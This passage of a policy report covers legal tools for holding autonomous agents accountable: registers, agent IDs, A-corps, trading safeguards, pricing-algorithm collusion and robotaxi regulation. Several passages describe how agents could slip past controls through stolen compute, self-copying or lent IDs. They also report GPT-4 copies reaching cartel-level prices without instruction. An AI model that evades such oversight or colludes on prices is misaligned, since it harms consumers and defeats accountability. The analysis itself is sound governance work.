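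One group of critics replied that judges would never read the statutes this way. Bayern answered in 2019 that courts routinely enforce whatever internal arrangements a company's founders choose, and that a judge's unease about robots would not change this. Neither side could cite a court decision about such a company.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in 2018 that the method would work and found it alarming. LoPucki expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime, since police would have no one to arrest. A ban in one state would do little, because states compete for registrations and a company can move its own to another state. Nobody could even identify these companies from American registers, which do not record who controls each entity.

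Arbel and colleagues note that Wyoming and Tennessee now recognise DAOs as legal entities, including some that an algorithm governs. A group like Ooki DAO can therefore register and obtain an address. This recognition also continues the competition among states that worried LoPucki.

### Companies and ownerless software on the four tests

A registered company passes the first test because a claimant can always find somewhere to deliver a lawsuit. Ownerless software is harder to sue or sanction. The CFTC got its judgment against Ooki DAO by serving founders it had already identified, and after *Van Loon* the Treasury could not use its sanctions power against the unchangeable parts of Tornado Cash.

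On the second test, a solvent company has the means and the motive to prevent harm, but a company set up with almost no assets, like Carlton's, has much less to lose. Ooki DAO's members had a motive to stay hidden. Storm could have stopped work on Tornado Cash, but could not have changed the smart contracts that processed the money.

Both cases do badly on the third because the legal response has been slow. The *New York Central* decision came 98 years after New York's first general registration law. Even if the Storm retrial starts on time, it will begin nearly five years after the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash.

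The results on the fourth test are mixed. Judge Orrick kept the Ooki case moving by accepting an unusual way of serving papers and considering four briefs from outside groups, but he still had to decide it without hearing from the defendant. Claimants can still use company registers to find out where to sue. The registers are much less useful to investigators who want to know who is in charge of a company, and states that get part of their revenue from registration fees have a reason not to change that.

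### Registering AI agents

Hadfield proposes two registers. The first, which she developed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, would cover the most powerful AI models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what risks they know of. They would not have to meet any safety standard, because the aim is to let officials learn what exists before they decide what to require.

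The second register would give each agent a public, lasting identity tied to a person or company, so that the supplier whose contract was broken could look up whom to sue. Private registers could do some of this, but Hadfield notes that they bind only those who join, so they would not help a stranger injured by an agent.

Hadfield relies mainly on the agent's trading partners for enforcement. Employers already face penalties if they hire someone without checking that the person may work in the country, and the law could similarly penalise a business that dealt with an agent without checking its registration. The state could also revoke the registration of an agent that broke the rules, and businesses would then have to stop dealing with it. Hadfield describes this as a kind of off-switch, but it would stop only the agent's lawful business. The program could keep running and could still do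 things that involve no registration check, such as breaking into a computer.

According to Blycha and colleagues, the existing protocols that agents use to log in and communicate can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues propose linking each registered agent to a legal person and checking its actions against machine-readable legal rules as it works. One limit they list is that some participants stay outside the system.

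### IDs for individual agents

A single register entry may not be enough for an agent that runs as thousands of copies. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance, roughly a single chat session or run of an agent. The ID would combine a unique identifier with information such as safety documents, a record of past incidents and links to any instances that created this one or that it created.

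Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several helpers, perhaps through different AI companies, and each helper shows its ID to the telephone service. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from the helpers to the original agent and then to the user. They admit that police might be able to trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

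An ID is useful only if people can trust it. An attacker might alter one in transit, forge one in a company's name or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures like those that already protect websites can prevent much of this, as long as nobody steals the keys. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that a breach in early 2026 at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens that agents used to identify themselves.

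Banks, telephone companies and websites would do most of the enforcing. They could limit how often an agent without an ID uses their services, or refuse large payments from it, and governments could require this for risky services. Secure website connections became normal in a similar way, without a central enforcer, after browsers began warning users about sites that lacked them. But Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now and would still let agents without IDs use most services. They worry that IDs could expose users' private information or let companies and governments track users.

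The main gap in ID systems is agents that people run on their own computers, because no AI company is involved to issue an ID. Ruan describes a growing network of such agents, built around the open-source agent software OpenClaw. Individual users run them on many different machines, and no central operator controls them. Users could also lend an ID to someone else, or start a new instance and paste in the old one's history to break the link between the two.

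Expert opinion on IDs for AI agents has become somewhat firmer. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that it was too early to know whether such schemes would work at scale. By August 2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treated lasting IDs, linked to the people or companies behind each agent, as a foundational control. It recommends that organisations build these IDs but does not show that they have reduced harm.

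### Giving agents their own assets

Registers and IDs trace an agent back to a human or a company. A more radical proposal would make the agent itself, or a legal entity that it runs, the defendant. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote *How to Count AIs*, argued in 2024 that AI systems with rights to own property and make contracts would have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. With Yonathan Arbel, they have since designed such a legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run.

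The design uses cryptographic keys to establish who acted. The owner gives the AI manager a secret key, and anything signed with that key counts as the A-corp's act. The manager can issue keys with narrower powers to other AI systems. One key might let a copy inspect a home network but not change it, and another might let a copy spend up to $100. A public register would hold the matching keys and limits, so a bank could check in moments whether an agent had authority for a payment. The A-corp could not escape liability for anything signed with a valid key by saying that an agent had exceeded its instructions.

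This avoids the problem of counting agents, which Arbel and colleagues think the law cannot otherwise solve. If one agent copies itself 17 times to fix a slow internet connection and something goes wrong, a court only needs to know which A-corp's key the agents used, not whether there were one, 17 or 18 of them.

Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to deter the AI systems themselves. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. A fine that takes these away makes its goal harder to reach, so a competent agent should take precautions, whether or not it feels anything. A-corps that gave their keys to unreliable agents would lose their money and disappear.

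This argument is plausible but untested. It assumes that agents plan far enough ahead to care about a future fine, and it is weak when the possible gain exceeds the A-corp's assets. Arbel and colleagues also concede that a human owner who disliked the AI's aims might take out all the money as dividends and close the A-corp. An owner who expected a lawsuit would be tempted to do the same. The law already lets creditors undo some such transfers, but they must first discover them.

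Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, so they would eventually require agents that act in public to work through A-corps. A business that failed to check an agent's credentials could share liability for the harm. Unregistered agents would lose access to banks and find it harder to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers whose contracts they could enforce. An agent running on stolen computing power would avoid this control, and one that could copy itself without access to a data centre might too. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report by Anthropic's security researchers on AI models that, according to its title, may be capable of such copying.

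Hadfield and Koh also consider legal personhood but are less committed to it. In their version, an agent would need assets in its own name that a court could seize. They also suggest licensing agents for particular kinds of work, such as finance, law or running critical infrastructure. They leave open how long a bad record should last, including whether an agent that broke one contract by accident should be banned forever.

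### Would personhood let developers off?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected the same year that companies would use such persons to shield themselves from liability. A company could give its riskiest work to an artificial person with few assets, keep the profits and leave victims to sue something that could not pay.

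Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability still leaves the owner's whole investment at risk. Courts could reach the owner's other assets if the A-corp had too little money or served to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered a wrongful act, or a developer who carelessly built a dangerous system, would still be liable. They propose limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register, and they would consider removing it if it worked badly. They also argue that making a human pay for harm that no human could have prevented would not deter anyone.

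Much of this reply is sound, especially for owners who give harmful orders. But its last step leaves out the fact, long stressed by economists of law, that even someone who cannot make an activity safer can do less of it. An owner of 10,000 agents who had to pay for every accident might run only 1,000, or wait for a more reliable model. Limited liability weakens this incentive, and victims still need someone to compensate them.

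The protection for victims of a careless developer may also be weaker than it looks. They would have to prove carelessness, and the developer holds most of the evidence about how its model works. If they failed, they could recover only what the A-corp owned. Strict liability for the developer or the user would remove the need to prove carelessness. Hadfield's register would work with such a rule, and it does not require legislators to make agents legal persons.

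If legislators do choose personhood, much will depend on how much money an agent must have before it may operate. Hadfield would require agents to hold assets or insurance to meet claims. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to hold varying amounts of capital, and expect businesses to avoid those that could not pay for a serious mistake. A business can make that choice before it signs a contract, but an accident victim, such as the pedestrian hit by a taxi in *Walkovszky*, cannot. The law in that case required the taxi to carry $10,000 of insurance.

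## Trading programs: rules for software that acts faster than people

A trading program decides when to buy or sell, at what price and in what amount, and sends the orders itself. Unlike Ooki DAO, it nearly always trades through a firm that the exchange knows, so there is usually someone to hold responsible. The main problem is that a faulty program can do great damage before its owner works out what is wrong. Two failures, in 2010 and 2012, shaped how regulators deal with this.

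### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint account of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with traders already nervous, a mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

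Volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume offers 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the program offers 4,500, even though no new buyers have appeared. The joint report found this kind of trading shortly before the market paused, when high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

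By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the E-mini steadied and soon began to recover.

Individual shares kept falling. Some firms' programs had shut down automatically, and their staff had to decide whether the prices they saw were real. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, 36 minutes after the sale began. Exchanges cancelled those extreme trades that evening as "clearly erroneous", but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many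 other trades at very low prices stood.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade over four days, using records that identified the accounts on both sides. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000, and their trading followed prices in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. The study therefore offers little evidence that the fast programs malfunctioned. They sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, as prices dropped further, but the statistics cannot establish how much of the drop this caused. The market could fail even if every program worked as designed, so testing programs one at a time is an incomplete safeguard.

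### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's failure to a router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that activated Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the code Power Peg needed to detect completed orders, and had never retested the function.

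On 1 August the eighth server began sending orders continuously. While handling 212 small customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. An internal system had sent employees 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

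Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. A group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a rival, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight bore most of the cost of its mistake.

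### Limits that stop an order before it leaves

Knight had broken the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010 and whose main requirements had already applied since July 2011. *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker connected to an exchange to have controls that reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must apply these controls to its own orders and to those of customers who trade through its connection, and must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. Its chief executive must certify every year that the system complies.

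Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm's controls were good enough. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Managers watched positions on a screen that did not show the limits or sound an alarm.

We can estimate how much a working limit on positions could have saved Knight. The firm built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute, and lost about 6.9% of their value. If positions grew at a steady rate r and the loss was a constant fraction k of their size, a limit of L would have stopped trading after L/r minutes, with a loss of k × L.

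| Limit on total positions | Time until the limit blocks new orders | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| No working limit (actual) | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The true figures would differ, because a smaller position is usually cheaper to sell and orders already sent could still go through. The broker also has to limit the sum of purchases and sales, rather than the difference between them. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold $3.15 billion of others, a difference of only $350 million. The tightest limit in the table might have blocked legitimate trades, because the account held positions from several sources.

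Some brokers still apply the rule poorly. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that examines American brokers, reports in its guidance, *Market Access Rule*, that some firms set limits too high to be useful, leave out certain types of order, or rely on another company's tools without understanding them.

### Pauses, tests and kill switches

Credit limits protect a firm and those it trades with, but they would not stop many solvent firms from selling at once. So regulators first responded to the Flash Crash by testing circuit breakers that paused trading in a single stock after a sharp price move. The exchanges then proposed price bands to replace the circuit breakers, as the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) describes. The SEC approved the bands on 31 May 2012, according to FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down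 (LULD) Plan*.

The bands follow a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the trading day, a large company's share averaging $25 can trade only within 5% of that price, between $23.75 and $26.25. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* gives wider bands for smaller companies and very cheap shares. If the lowest price at which anyone will sell drops to the lower band, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders there. Otherwise, the share's main exchange stops trading for five minutes, and the LULD Plan allows it to extend the pause by another five. The pause gives people time to check the news and change their programs' instructions.

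Pauses can also make securities harder to price. On 24 August 2015 the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 securities, many of them exchange-traded funds, whose prices depend on the shares they hold. Traders struggled to price a fund when some of those shares were not trading. The SEC and the exchanges kept adjusting the system and made it permanent in 2019.

The European Union relied more on preparation. Under MiFID II, a package of financial market laws that took effect in January 2018, a firm must test a trading program away from the live market before using it. The firm must also have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. Markets Media reported before the law took effect that a firm giving clients direct access to a market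 would also have to keep them within pre-set trading and credit limits.

An error at Citigroup's London office in May 2022 tested Britain's version of these rules. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the remaining $189 billion to a program that began selling. The trader had dismissed a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings, most of which he could not see without scrolling. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before he cancelled the order. The blocks prevented a much larger sale, but the pop-up was of little use because a hurried trader could dismiss it. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million.

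### Records and spoofing prosecutions

Investigators can use trading records to find out whose program did what. The SEC and the CFTC took nearly five months to publish their full account of the Flash Crash, partly because stock exchanges and brokers kept separate records. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that follows each order from the broker that received it through every change, cancellation and trade. Brokers began reporting to it only in 2020. European exchanges must require their members to mark each order with the program that generated it and the person responsible.

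Such records are especially useful against spoofing, which is misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Congress explicitly banned the practice in 2010. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the ban, used programs that placed a small order he wanted to fill on one side of the market and large orders on the other. The large orders moved the price towards his small one, and the programs cancelled them within a fraction of a second. A jury convicted him in 2015 after the programmer he had hired testified that the software was meant to avoid filling the large orders.

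This evidence mattered because prosecutors must prove intent. If a program learned to spoof by trial and error, for an owner who had asked only for profit, prosecutors would have no programmer to describe the plan. Even with a human culprit, detection can be slow. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, placed large deceptive orders in the E-mini on the day of the Flash Crash. The joint report did not mention him, and American prosecutors did not charge him until 2015. He pleaded guilty the next year. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

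### What gave regulators their grip

All these controls rely on the structure of the market. Shares and futures trade on a limited number of venues, and a program can reach them only through a licensed member, which has capital at stake and can lose its licence. The exchange records every order. It can also stop trading for everyone and undo some trades afterwards, which few other institutions can do. An AI agent that works across the open internet may never pass through a comparable point of control.

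AI agents have not yet seriously tested this system. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She is concerned that many agents might react alike to the same event and deepen a market fall. The Bank is experimenting with simulated markets to find out which designs cause such herding and whether a market-wide kill switch for faulty models would help. Human traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026) for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* gave the risk of rogue agents as one reason to expect a long wait for agentic trading.

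American regulators were still gathering views in autumn 2026. The CFTC (2026) announced a series of public discussions on new financial technology, and its chairman asked the industry for advice on AI, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The law has had much more difficulty with programs that set the prices of ordinary goods. American and European antitrust laws prohibit competitors from agreeing on prices, but they generally allow a seller to watch a rival's prices and decide alone not to undercut them. This distinction caused fewer problems when people set prices, because rivals usually found it hard to keep prices high without talking to each other.

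Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs could manage it. Two programs sold competing products in a simulated market. Each saw only the prices from the previous round, chose one of 15 prices and kept a table of how much long-run profit it expected from each choice. After every round it updated the relevant entry:

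new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the weight the program gives to new experience, and δ is the weight it gives to future profit. The programs often tried random prices at first, but did so less and less as they learned.

Calvano and colleagues scored the results with Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN), where π is the average profit, πN the profit under competition and πM the profit if one owner controlled both sellers. Competition scores 0 and full monopoly scores 1. With a production cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9, though nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both returned to about the old level over the next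 few rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels hold together. With four sellers, the score fell to about 0.56.

One objection is that the programs learned very slowly. They needed about 850,000 rounds on average, which would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. A seller could train a program in a simulator first, but the program might then face rivals that behave differently from the simulated ones.

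Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that the danger extends beyond simulations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of users, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often and responding to rivals faster. Stations without a nearby competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. In areas with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which fits programs slowly learning not to undercut each other but does not prove it, because the researchers inferred who used the software and could not see how it chose prices.

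Language models weaken the objection about slow learning. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had copies of GPT-4 set prices, with access to the market's history and their own notes from earlier rounds. The models reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, with no special training. Small changes in the instructions affected the result. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales, though neither version mentioned collusion. A shopkeeper could therefore write innocent instructions and end up charging cartel prices without knowing why. GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, and real markets have more sellers and less predictable customers, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

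### RealPage and the new state laws

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice and eight states sued it, alleging that it used confidential lease data from landlords to help them push rents up together. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed not to use competing landlords' private data in setting rents, except that it could train its models on such data once it was at least a year old. It would also accept a court-appointed monitor, but would pay no fine and admit no wrongdoing.

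The case was easier than one about the petrol stations would be, because the landlords used the same supplier and gave it private information. Sharing a supplier is not always enough for liability. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software, because each hotel had chosen it independently and the claim did not rest on pooling their confidential data.

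States have moved faster than Congress. In December 2025, New York began banning landlords from using software that combines data from several owners to recommend rents. In January 2026, Connecticut began restricting rent-setting software that uses competitors' private data. A California law that took effect the same month covers all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and pressuring others to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier to sue, because a plaintiff's complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the defendants.

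These laws mainly target shared software or shared data. Two shops that use different programs, each learning from prices on the other's website, would probably fall outside all three. A ban on high prices reached this way would be hard to write, because a judge would need to know the competitive price and tell a shop what its program should have done instead.

### Trading and pricing programs on the four tests

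Trading programs do well on the first test, since a licensed firm answers for each order. On the second, Knight had the money and strong reason to install a working limit but did not. Liability alone did not make it careful, which is a reason to require specific controls and inspect them. On the third, regulators began testing circuit breakers within weeks of the Flash Crash and adopted the market access rule within six months, though the shared audit trail took ten years. Markets still bring buyers and sellers together, although the 2015 pauses disrupted this for a morning.

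Pricing programs do much worse. When they raise prices without an agreement, customers usually have nobody to sue. The sellers could prevent the harm, since they choose the software and its instructions, but they have a motive not to. Knight lost $460 million when its program failed, whereas a petrol station earns more when its program learns not to compete.

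## Driverless cars: an autonomous AI system under permits, recalls and insurance

A driverless car is an AI agent because it plans and carries out a journey with nobody at the wheel. Like a trading program, it acts before any supervisor could correct it, and its mistakes can injure people who never chose to use it. Most American experience with driverless cars comes from two companies. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its robotaxi service to the public in 2020 and now operates in 15 metropolitan areas. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), began charging passengers in San Francisco in 2022 and stopped all driverless service in October 2023.

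### California's permits

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states license drivers. Federal law does not require companies to get driving software approved before using it on the road, so California created something like a driving licence for companies.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permission in stages. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for a deployment permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for cars. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver and six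 have received a permit to test without one. California also requires each company to show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own assets.

To charge passengers, a company needs a second permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates services such as limousines and ride-hailing. The two agencies' approvals can come months apart. In November 2025, the DMV approved a larger operating area for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo then asked the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan for that area. That approval took effect on 14 August 2026 (CPUC, 2026), almost nine months after the DMV's.

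Traffic tickets were harder to adapt because California law assumed that someone was driving. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and could do little except contact the company. Texas had avoided this problem in 2017 by treating the owner of the driving system as the operator. Since July 2026, Californian officers have been able to send the company a Notice of AV Noncompliance, which carries no automatic fine. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies driverless cars, told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company. He thought that counting violations might be enough, depending on how regulators use the count.

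Regulators also need information about crashes. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. But it does not require them to report how far their cars travel, so officials cannot calculate a company's crash rate from these reports alone. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and California's new rules make mileage reports compulsory within the state.

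### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over as programmed. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, before it stopped. She survived with serious injuries.

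Cruise staff met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but that those in the meetings did not mention it. They meant to let a video show what had happened, but in some meetings a poor internet connection kept it from playing properly. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

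The DMV learned of it from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash.

Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted filing a false report. These sums were small next to the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. Those reasons were probably genuine, but Cruise had also lost its main market and much of its management, which left it in a poor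 position to catch up with Waymo.

### Recalls without a garage

NHTSA can require a recall when a vehicle has a safety defect. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to the owners, who have to take their cars to a dealer, and some never do. Waymo owns its whole fleet and sends new software to the cars itself.

In 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 driverless cars because of a software fault that made some of them drive on when they should have waited for a school bus. American drivers must wait while a stopped school bus flashes its red lights. Waymo had designed its cars not to get in the way of buses, and in August 2025 it released software that changed how they predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were blocking it, and drove on.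 Waymo identified the first case on 22 September and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Because software is easy to copy, one release put the same fault in all these cars, but Waymo could also correct them all within two weeks of starting the update.

Waymo did not decide to call the software update a recall until 2 December, when every car already had it. The recall still created a public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed. Most of the violations it is examining happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

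Some recalls begin with a restriction because the company has no fix yet. After a problem with flooded roads in spring 2026, NHTSA recorded that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's explanation that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars, started installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

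The fix did not last. Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). That week three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

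The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, effective 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the agency found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where workers and equipment were present. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the ban covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, and lasts until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. The rules of April 2026 expressly allowed such targeted restrictions, so the DMV could close the freeways to Waymo without ending its service on city streets.

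The California DMV has no power outside the state, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the other areas affected. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second freeway halt of the year. A Waymo spokesperson said the company wanted to evaluate its performance (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

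On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent one. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic, and followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Waymo finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

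### How safe the cars are

The main evidence comes from Waymo, which compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same places. It counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and human drivers' crashes from police records. It leaves out freeways and adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Companies report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. Their study, *Rise of the machines*, came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. A third study, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo in 2024, counted insurance claims and compared them with claims against drivers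 in the same postal areas.

| Study | Waymo's driverless miles | What it counted | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–24 | Crashes a person would probably report to police | 68% fewer |
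| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million, to July 2024 | Claims for injury | 92% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million, to July 2024 | Claims for property damage | 88% fewer |

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a rate 82% lower. Waymo adjusts the human rate upward on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. The advantage has also held up as the fleet grew. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found a significantly lower injury crash rate over the first 56.7 million miles.

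The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one. They also found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. Waymo's car was empty in about half of its crashes, so fewer people could be hurt, which benefits the public but is not evidence of better driving.

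IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it had to use Waymo's mileage figures because no other company published enough to allow a comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also calls for better federal monitoring. Teoh and colleagues consider their method unsustainable because researchers cannot keep reading every report as fleets grow.

Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on city streets. They provide no evidence about freeways, because Waymo and IIHS both left them out of the human comparison. The November incidents would not have been counted on any road, because driving into a work zone without hitting anyone is not recorded as a crash. Waymo can therefore have an excellent crash record and still pose a hazard that the DMV is right to stop.

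### Britain's answer to the missing driver

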